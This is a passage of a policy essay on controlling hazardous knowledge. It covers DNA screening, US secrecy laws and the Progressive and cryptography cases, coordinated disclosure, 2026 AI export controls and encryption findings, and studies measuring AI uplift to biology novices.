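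Some plans are too dangerous to publish, so Esvelt suggests that scientists who want to build from scratch any virus that can infect mammalian cells should first submit their plans to a confidential panel with varied expertise and no conflicts of interest. Because the panel would only give advice, scientists might be more willing to consult it, but someone determined to go ahead could ignore it. Researchers would also need to be able to return to the panel if they got a surprising result.

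Some hazardous information will get out anyway, so Esvelt also suggests changing how people cite it. Each citation of a dangerous paper seems harmless, but together they guide readers to the worst details. He therefore cites no source for some of the already public hazards he describes, and asks authors, editors and journalists to consider doing the same.

The other safeguard is to screen DNA orders, so that knowing a virus's sequence isn't enough to obtain it. In 2018 screening was voluntary, and companies with about a fifth of the market didn't take part. Esvelt proposed a shared international system that would check encrypted orders against an encrypted list of hazards. Companies could keep their customers' designs secret, and no expert who contributed to the list would know what the others had added, since a complete list would itself be an information hazard. He estimated that governments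 could halve the price of screened DNA for about $500 million a year, compared with the roughly $7 billion the United States was spending on biodefence. Journals could help by rejecting papers that relied on unscreened DNA.

The proposed system looked for exact matches, so it would miss the redesigned proteins that Wittmann's group later tested and would now need other methods as well. The American government has chosen a purchasing rule over a subsidy. According to Harvard Medical School's list, by 13 July 2027 recipients of federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, and by 11 October they must do the same for machines that make DNA in the laboratory. Buyers who take no federal money are exempt.

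## Secrecy imposed by the state

Unlike a funder, which can attach conditions only to its own money, a government can make it a crime to reveal certain knowledge, in some cases even for someone who worked it out alone from public sources.

### Four legal instruments

American law offers four main ways to keep technical knowledge secret. They differ most in what brings them into force.

| Instrument | What it covers | What triggers it |
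|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | An authorised official decides that disclosure could damage national security |
| "Born secret" rule | Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Nothing: secrecy is automatic until officials lift it |
| Patent secrecy order | An invention in a patent application | A government agency decides that publication would harm national security |
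| Export control | Listed technology, or an item named in a letter to a company | Someone sends it abroad or releases it to a foreigner at home |

Under an executive order that President Obama issued in 2009, an official who classifies information must be able to describe the damage its disclosure could do. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide crimes or mistakes or to prevent embarrassment. It doesn't stop a privately funded scientist from discovering the same information and publishing it.

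The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers nearly all information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law treats it as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official having to examine it first.

Patent secrecy orders also reach private inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly, and more than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. The inventor can claim compensation but can be imprisoned for disclosing the invention.

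Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rules exempt widely distributed software, an exception that reflects the constitutional protection of free speech.

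### The Progressive case

The government tested the born-secret rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, believed that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons. To make the point, he set out to discover how a hydrogen bomb works. Without a security clearance, he read encyclopedias and government publications, toured weapons factories, and interviewed people who knew the industry. He then pieced together the principle for an article in The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin.

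The Department of Energy saw a draft of the article, objected that it contained Restricted Data, and offered to rewrite the sensitive parts. The editors refused. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication, which American courts almost never do. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He reasoned that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear annihilation, which would be worse than the damage to press freedom from mistakenly barring it.

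The government's argument that a combination of public facts could be secret became harder to maintain as the case went on. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a more detailed weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, because officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the case, set out his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One of them, the Madison Press Connection, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

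A secret that people can infer from public facts lasts only until someone works it out, and the lawsuit gave more people a reason to try. It also made the article more informative. A reader in February could not have known whether an amateur's reconstruction was right, but the government was unlikely to sue over a wrong one. Officials risk confirming a correct guess whenever they try to censor it. They can avoid this by refusing to comment on any guess, but then they have to let the correct ones be published.

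Morland worked out the idea behind the weapon, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. The measurements, computer codes and engineering needed to turn that idea into a weapon stayed secret, as did the designers' tacit knowledge. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb, though a government that had used it would have no reason to admit it.

### The dispute over cryptography

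Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, had little competition from American universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical way to do it the following year. The NSA had reason to worry, because foreign governments could read the same papers and choose better codes.

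In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that presenting cryptography research at international meetings might break US export laws. The agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers were confident they could defend Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at the university, but were less sure about his students, so Hellman presented two students' papers for them at a conference that October.

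The patent office issued secrecy orders on two inventions in 1978. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was a voice scrambler that a group in Seattle had built with its own money. Davida and the Seattle group both went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months. Justice Department lawyers also advised that the government could not constitutionally require export licences for cryptographic ideas that private researchers had developed themselves.

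The NSA's legal options looked weak, so it negotiated. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The agency seldom asked for changes, and the arrangement gradually lapsed. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose work Hellman had presented, and Xerox agreed to withhold it. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

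Academic cryptography grew into a large field with its own conferences, and public-key methods came to protect online banking and shopping. British government mathematicians had discovered the main ideas first, between 1970 and 1974, but their agency kept the work secret until 1997. Outsiders found the same ideas independently within a few years. If the academics had also kept quiet, the public would have waited much longer for the benefits. The harm to intelligence gathering is unknown, because only the intelligence agencies could say how many messages they lost the ability to read.

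### The case against secrecy

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, "The Weapon of Openness", that a free country that relies on secrecy gives up its main advantage over a dictatorship, because open research advances faster. He thought such a country would be stronger in the long run if it published more of its research and let its rivals read it.

Whether Kantrowitz was right depends on what counts as strength. Suppose a country's technology improves by 10 percent a year if its research is open and 7 percent if it is secret, and that a rival copies open work after two years and secret work after five. After ten years of openness, the country's technology will be 2.6 times as good as it was at the start, and its rival's 2.1 times. After ten years of secrecy, the figures will be 2.0 and 1.4. The country has better technology under openness but a bigger lead under secrecy,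 40 percent instead of 21. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests why his argument works well for computers or medicine, where people mainly want progress, and badly for weapons of mass destruction, where nobody gains if both sides have better ones.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. In 1993 the American government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls by a secret method while letting officials with legal authority listen in. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, examined a related device and found that users could defeat the listening feature. Government experts had reviewed the method in private, but outsiders could not freely look for flaws before the government committed to the design.

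Officials sometimes use secrecy to hide mistakes. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission instructed its staff to classify documents on human experiments if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In some of these experiments, doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold the report of a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who had died in it. The government had argued that releasing the report would endanger national security, but when it became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment. Rules against classifying embarrassing facts are hard to enforce when the only people who can read the file are those it would embarrass.

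Secrets give officials a power that Kantrowitz distrusted, and can also cut them off from good advice. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled warning Henry Kissinger in 1968 that people with high clearances stop learning from anyone who lacks one, because they keep thinking about how little that person knows. Voters also can't judge a weapons programme, or the officials who run it, if they aren't allowed to know what it does.

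### How much time secrecy bought

Defenders of secrecy can reply that it only has to cause a delay. In 1970 a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon doubted that secret technical information would stay secure for even five years, and thought one year more realistic. The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that some secrets last longer. The table leaves out tests of intermediate designs.

| Country | First fission bomb test | First true hydrogen bomb test | Gap |
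|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

France's hydrogen bomb program is the best evidence that secrecy can delay a weapon. France had good physicists, money and a working fission bomb, and a hydrogen bomb was known to be possible, yet France took longer to get from one to the other than the United States, which had invented both. According to French participants, the designer Michel Carayol thought of the right principle in 1967, but his colleagues did not see its importance until a British official hinted that it was correct. France tested a hydrogen bomb within a year. Withholding one idea, or even the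 confirmation of one, probably delayed a capable state by years, although the French government had also been slow to make the project a priority.

The same secret held China back much less. Chinese scientists had started work on the hydrogen bomb before their first fission test, so the gap in the table understates how long they worked on it, but they found the principle without a hint.

Theft is further evidence that withheld details can matter. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges that he had access to at a European company, and his network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Those governments would not have paid for designs they could easily have produced themselves. But a single leak was enough to end the secrecy for Pakistan and the three other countries.

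Cryptography provides a clearer measure of how long state secrecy can last. In about 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request, while designing their own cipher to resist it. The secret lasted some 16 years, until academics published the method in about 1990. That was far longer than the British secret lasted, probably because few outsiders were looking for the method at first and the insiders had no product to sell that would have revealed it.

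In all of these cases, secrecy worked alongside other barriers, such as the difficulty of enriching uranium and producing plutonium. Secrecy alone would have caused much shorter delays.

### Testing AI behind closed doors

The American government began to apply several of these instruments to AI in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that calls for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, companies may voluntarily let officials examine it for up to 30 days. The order rules out using its provisions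 to create a compulsory licence.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to stop publishing assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had a new name and no permanent leader, and was still not publishing.

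Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser in June to ask that the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was the centre's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, work that had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. An archived version of *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) shows that his office at first described the letter as the work of a bipartisan coalition, but the letter carries only his signature.

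The officials' worry and Budd's objection concern different parts of an assessment. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with an attack could be a data hazard, and a ranking of models by hacking skill could draw attackers to the best one. A finding that a product leaks its users' data mostly helps those users. The centre could publish findings like this and keep its test methods secret. But Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

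The rules themselves also became secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Officials later declined to hand over key documents about the framework despite an agreement in a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and asked AI companies to pause work that might help break encryption. Classifying a dangerous test result can be defended because the result would help an attacker, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which agency decides, by what standard, and how a company can appeal.

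### Export controls on AI

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials were responding to a report that someone had got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

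Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and the legal basis is doubtful. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fit the definition of technology fairly well, but a user who asks a question and gets an answer never sees them. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government could respond that rivals can extract some of the technology by training their own models on many such answers, but the regulations don't treat the possibility of reverse-engineering ordinary software as a release.

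The controls also hurt defenders. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some of the agency's analysts lost access to the model. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Commerce restored Mythos to about 100 vetted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Five Democratic senators accepted in a letter that the government might have had real security concerns, but they objected that the standards were opaque and warned that customers who can't predict when they will lose access to an American model may choose a Chinese one (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

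China has also proposed export controls, but it has published the list of technologies they cover. On 16 October it issued a draft that would add 40 technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technologies for large models trained on sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Exporting less sensitive technologies would require a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, so the draft does not raise the question that made the American letter contentious. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since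 the day the draft appeared.

The draft exempts any technology that has already been made public through open-source release or academic papers. Chinese officials therefore don't have to defend a secret that others could assemble from a library, as the American government had to when it tried to suppress Morland's article. But the exemption also means that a dangerous technique falls outside the controls as soon as someone publishes it. It gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final, since a later open-source release of restricted technology would still need a licence, though a simplified one.

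## Telling defenders first

Keeping a flaw secret can stop people from learning about it, but doesn't repair it. If someone can repair the flaw, the discoverer can tell them first and the public later. Software researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

### How it works

The discoverer reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the product, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maintainer confirms the problem, finds out which versions have it, then writes and tests a fix. Meanwhile the two sides agree on a publication date, or the discoverer sets one. By that date the maintainer should have released the fix and told customers, in a short notice, to install it. The discoverer then publishes the technical details, sometimes after a further wait to give customers time to install the fix.

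When products from many companies share a flaw, the companies try to release their fixes on the same day, because the first fix shows attackers where to look in the other products. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that attackers could corrupt the internet's address system to send people to fake websites. He told a small group of experts, who met privately at Microsoft in March, and on 8 July several large companies released fixes together. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference in August. But the warning and the fixes had revealed enough for a skilled outsider to work out the flaw. On 21 July, 13 days after the release, one researcher posted a guess that was largely right, and a firm that knew the details confirmed it by mistake.

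### Silence, full disclosure and deadlines

The argument for openness about security goes back to 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole design, as long as the key stays secret. Sooner or later the enemy will capture a machine or bribe a clerk, and an army can change a key far more easily than a design. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle can publish their work and invite others to attack it. The makers of the Clipper chip kept their method secret and missed that scrutiny.

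Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle when to publish a flaw. A system with a serious flaw already fails his test, and its users are safe only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Software companies once relied heavily on attackers not knowing, and often ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. From 1993, many researchers responded by posting full details to a mailing list called Bugtraq, so that customers could protect themselves and companies had to act. In 2001, after several damaging computer worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called this practice "information anarchy" and complained that it gave attackers their blueprints.

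Deadlines are a compromise between the two positions. Without one, a company can leave a flaw in place for years without its customers knowing. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that once a flaw was public, a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives companies 90 days. Google reported in 2019 that companies had met the deadline for about 96 percent of the flaws the team found. If attackers are already using a flaw, the team allows only seven days, because by then secrecy mostly keeps the victims from learning about it.

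### How often others find the same flaw

A long deadline is risky if somebody else is likely to find the flaw before it expires. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often flaws are rediscovered. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws in web browsers, Android phones and a common encryption library. They estimated that at least two people independently discover 15 to 20 percent of such flaws within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the RAND Corporation, studied about 200 exploits, or working methods of using a flaw, that a private group had kept secret. Outsiders found and published only 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws in a year, and the average exploit lasted nearly seven years.

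The samples probably explain much of the difference. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to the makers, often in software that many researchers were examining. The RAND exploits came from specialists who had good reason to prefer obscure flaws, and RAND's researchers could not count rediscoveries that another attacker kept secret. Neither study covers a period when AI could search for flaws at scale.

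Rediscovery may also happen early. Herr and colleagues found that about 14 percent of the Android flaws were reported by someone else within 60 days and 20 percent within 90, but hardly any more by 120 days. If people tend to find the same flaw at about the same time, perhaps because a new tool or technique has appeared, secrecy is least reliable in the first weeks.

### The encryption findings of 2026

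In late 2026, AI companies had to decide what to tell defenders about weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. No single maintainer could fix such weaknesses. Public-key cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. A large quantum computer, if anyone built one, could reverse the calculations in common use, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been issuing replacement standards since 2024. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the replacements as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such computers.

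The companies had been talking to officials since the summer. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing unit that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public learned of this in a confusing week. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, Sabin (2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged it even less practical than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Its announcement, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *NSA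 Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency named neither the companies nor the systems.

The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade.

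Many people confused the published attack with the undisclosed discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, explains that the published attack concerned the new standards, while the undisclosed discovery concerned methods already in use. He writes that, in the absence of details, people online claimed that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. An American official felt the need to say, "Bank accounts are not being drained."

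On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the findings in a joint statement. They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the attack published on 30 November, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

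Outsiders can't check most of this, but Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, supported some of it. The NSA had briefed the centre, and Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid" and agreed that it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Few others will be as quick. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for American national security systems must use the new methods from 1 January 2027, but that Google's target for its own systems is 2029. According to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (Ars Technica,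 2026), a June executive order gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to change how they agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a final cut-off at the end of 2035, though *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST is considering retiring the older methods sooner.

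### A warning that is also a clue

The NSA's warning was an idea hazard because it revealed to adversaries that there was something to find. Other people then narrowed the search. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed. Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main public-key methods, could be at risk. He may only have been repeating standard advice, since quantum computers threaten both methods anyway, but a foreign code-breaker would have noticed that it came from someone whose company had been briefed.

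In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had already publicly warned that AI might break the mathematics behind public-key encryption. The December announcements confirmed that two companies had found real weaknesses this way. Such confirmation can be valuable, as it was to the French hydrogen bomb designers. But a rival would still need to find new mathematics, which is much harder than guessing a software flaw from its fix. Keeping the discovery dates secret probably helps, because the dates would show roughly how much work the discovery took.

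Without a warning, though, few organisations would hurry to replace methods that still seem to work. Waiting is also unusually risky with encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, and no later upgrade can protect a message that somebody has already copied.

The mathematician Michele Mosca has a rule for this problem. If data must stay secret for x years, and moving to new encryption takes y years, then some of the data is at risk if x + y is greater than z, the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Suppose medical records must stay private for ten years, the move takes four, and the old encryption fails in eight. A record sent today will be readable for the last two of its ten years, and one sent just before the move finishes will be readable for the last six. Even finishing the move today would not protect records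 that somebody copied during the past two years.

By this reasoning, each month between the discovery and the warning let adversaries collect another month of traffic. Officials and companies had a reason to wait, since they needed to check the findings and prepare instructions. But the public part of the warning contained no technical detail, and much of the advice repeated what the NSA had already said about quantum computers. An earlier warning might have done little harm, though that is hard to judge without knowing when the companies made the discoveries.

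Reporting a weakness to the NSA also raises a conflict of interest, because the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, and the next month the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. In 2026 the agency chose to warn the public, and VandeHei reports it did so sooner than even the companies expected.

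### Whether to slow the research

The agency may also have tried to stop the companies from finding more. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a newspaper report that the agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement announced no pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since disputed these accounts.

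The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived decades of open attack. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too.

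One argument for restriction is that rivals might steal the work. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could use stolen results to make progress. A company that develops a weakness into a practical attack may have something worth stealing years before most organisations have replaced the old methods. A pause would gain only months if rival laboratories are only months behind, but keeping the work to a small, well-guarded team could gain much more time if theft is their quickest route.

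The answer may differ between old and new methods. Once defenders know they must abandon an old method and have a replacement, making the attack on it more practical helps them only a little, mainly by showing which systems to move first, but it helps a thief a great deal. Finding attacks on the new standards helps defenders more, because most of the world is about to rely on those standards and designers can still easily change them. Anthropic's published attack was research of this second kind, and a blanket pause would have stopped it too.

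### When repair is slow, impossible or overwhelmed

Coordinated disclosure works best when a fix takes weeks. The table shows the chance that nobody else finds a flaw before it is fixed, assuming a constant rate of rediscovery. The first two rates come from the 2017 studies, and the third is invented to show what might happen if AI made rediscovery much more common.

| Time the repair takes | 5.7% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
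|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99% | 95% | 84% |
| One year | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| Four years | 79% | 41% | 6% |
| Nine years | 59% | 13% | 0.2% |

The first federal deadline for replacing the old encryption is roughly four years away, and NIST's final deadline is roughly nine. Rates for software flaws may be a poor guide to mathematics, and the Android figures suggest that the rate isn't constant. Even so, nobody should plan on the weaknesses staying secret until the last systems have switched to new encryption.

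The NSA warns that some security features built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the equipment. Car makers faced a similar problem in 2012, when researchers told a chip manufacturer that thieves could defeat the electronic immobilisers in many models. In 2013 Volkswagen won an English court order blocking publication of the researchers' paper, which appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed. The delay gave manufacturers time to improve new cars, but it did much less for people who already owned the old ones, because no software update could repair the chip. In biology there is often no maintainer to tell, as with mousepox.

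AI creates a different problem by finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and AI tools start reporting 50. The backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 60 after two months, when a new report waits three months for its turn. From then on, every new report misses a 90-day deadline. After a year the backlog is 360 and the wait is 18 months. Researchers who keep to their deadlines will publish hundreds of unrepaired flaws, but extending the deadlines gives attackers with similar tools more time to find the same flaws.

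Fixing the most dangerous flaws first reduces the harm, and AI can help write the repairs. But somebody still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything, and customers have to install it. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers who can't hire more staff. Giving defenders early access to the tool that finds the flaws would help more than sending them a longer list of flaws. This was part of the reasoning behind Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos.

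## When the knowledge is inside an AI model

Most controls on dangerous knowledge are designed for knowledge in documents or in people's heads. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has some properties of both. It learns from an enormous collection of text and stores what it learns in its weights, which anyone who has the file can copy like a document. It also answers questions, as an expert would.

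### What a model adds to a library

Much of the hazardous information a model can provide is already public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, points out that novices can still find and understand it faster with a model than by searching the internet. Lewis and colleagues compared what an attacker needs to the pieces of a puzzle. A model may have been trained on all the papers that contain the pieces, and can explain them to someone who wouldn't have known which papers to look for.

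Readers can't ask a paper why their experiment failed, but they can describe the failure to an AI model, show it a photograph and ask follow-up questions. The model can therefore give a novice some of the help that would otherwise have to come from an experienced colleague. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. But Polanyi argued that people can't put all their tacit knowledge into words, and the test measured only the part they can.

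A capable model may also rediscover a result that scientists have withheld. Bengio and colleagues report that AI "co-scientists", which help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments, have reproduced findings that scientists had not yet published. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 suggest that models can help find dangerous results too. If many people have such a model, any of them might rediscover a withheld result, so withholding a paper is likely to keep the result secret for less time.

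A company that runs a model on its own computers has controls that a journal lacks once a paper is out. It can refuse certain questions, keep records of what people ask, ban users and tighten its rules later.

### Testing novices at a computer

A model's danger depends on its uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as a ratio. If 5 percent of people succeed at a task with ordinary tools and 20 percent succeed with a model, the uplift is 4. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. But in a small study, one lucky success could produce that result.

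In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated for two months between using several AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single long task, either with or without AI. The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that took up to 13 hours.

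People with AI got just over 17 percent of answers right, and people without it got about 5 percent. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

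AI made no clear difference on one task, where people scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage of AI because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, novices may gain from a model largely because it finds and selects the right information. This evidence is weak because it comes from one task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

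The models usually did better alone than the novices using them, so more skilful users might have gained more. Nearly 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The study acknowledges that it creates an attention hazard by showing that AI can substitute for expertise. It justifies publication on the grounds that governments and developers can't respond to a danger they don't know about.

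### Testing novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger test of practical skill. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use the internet either with or without the leading AI models. The novices had training in safety and in using AI, but none in biology. The models ran without safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted five relatively harmless tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus.

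Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did get further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and AI users considered AI less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

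So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

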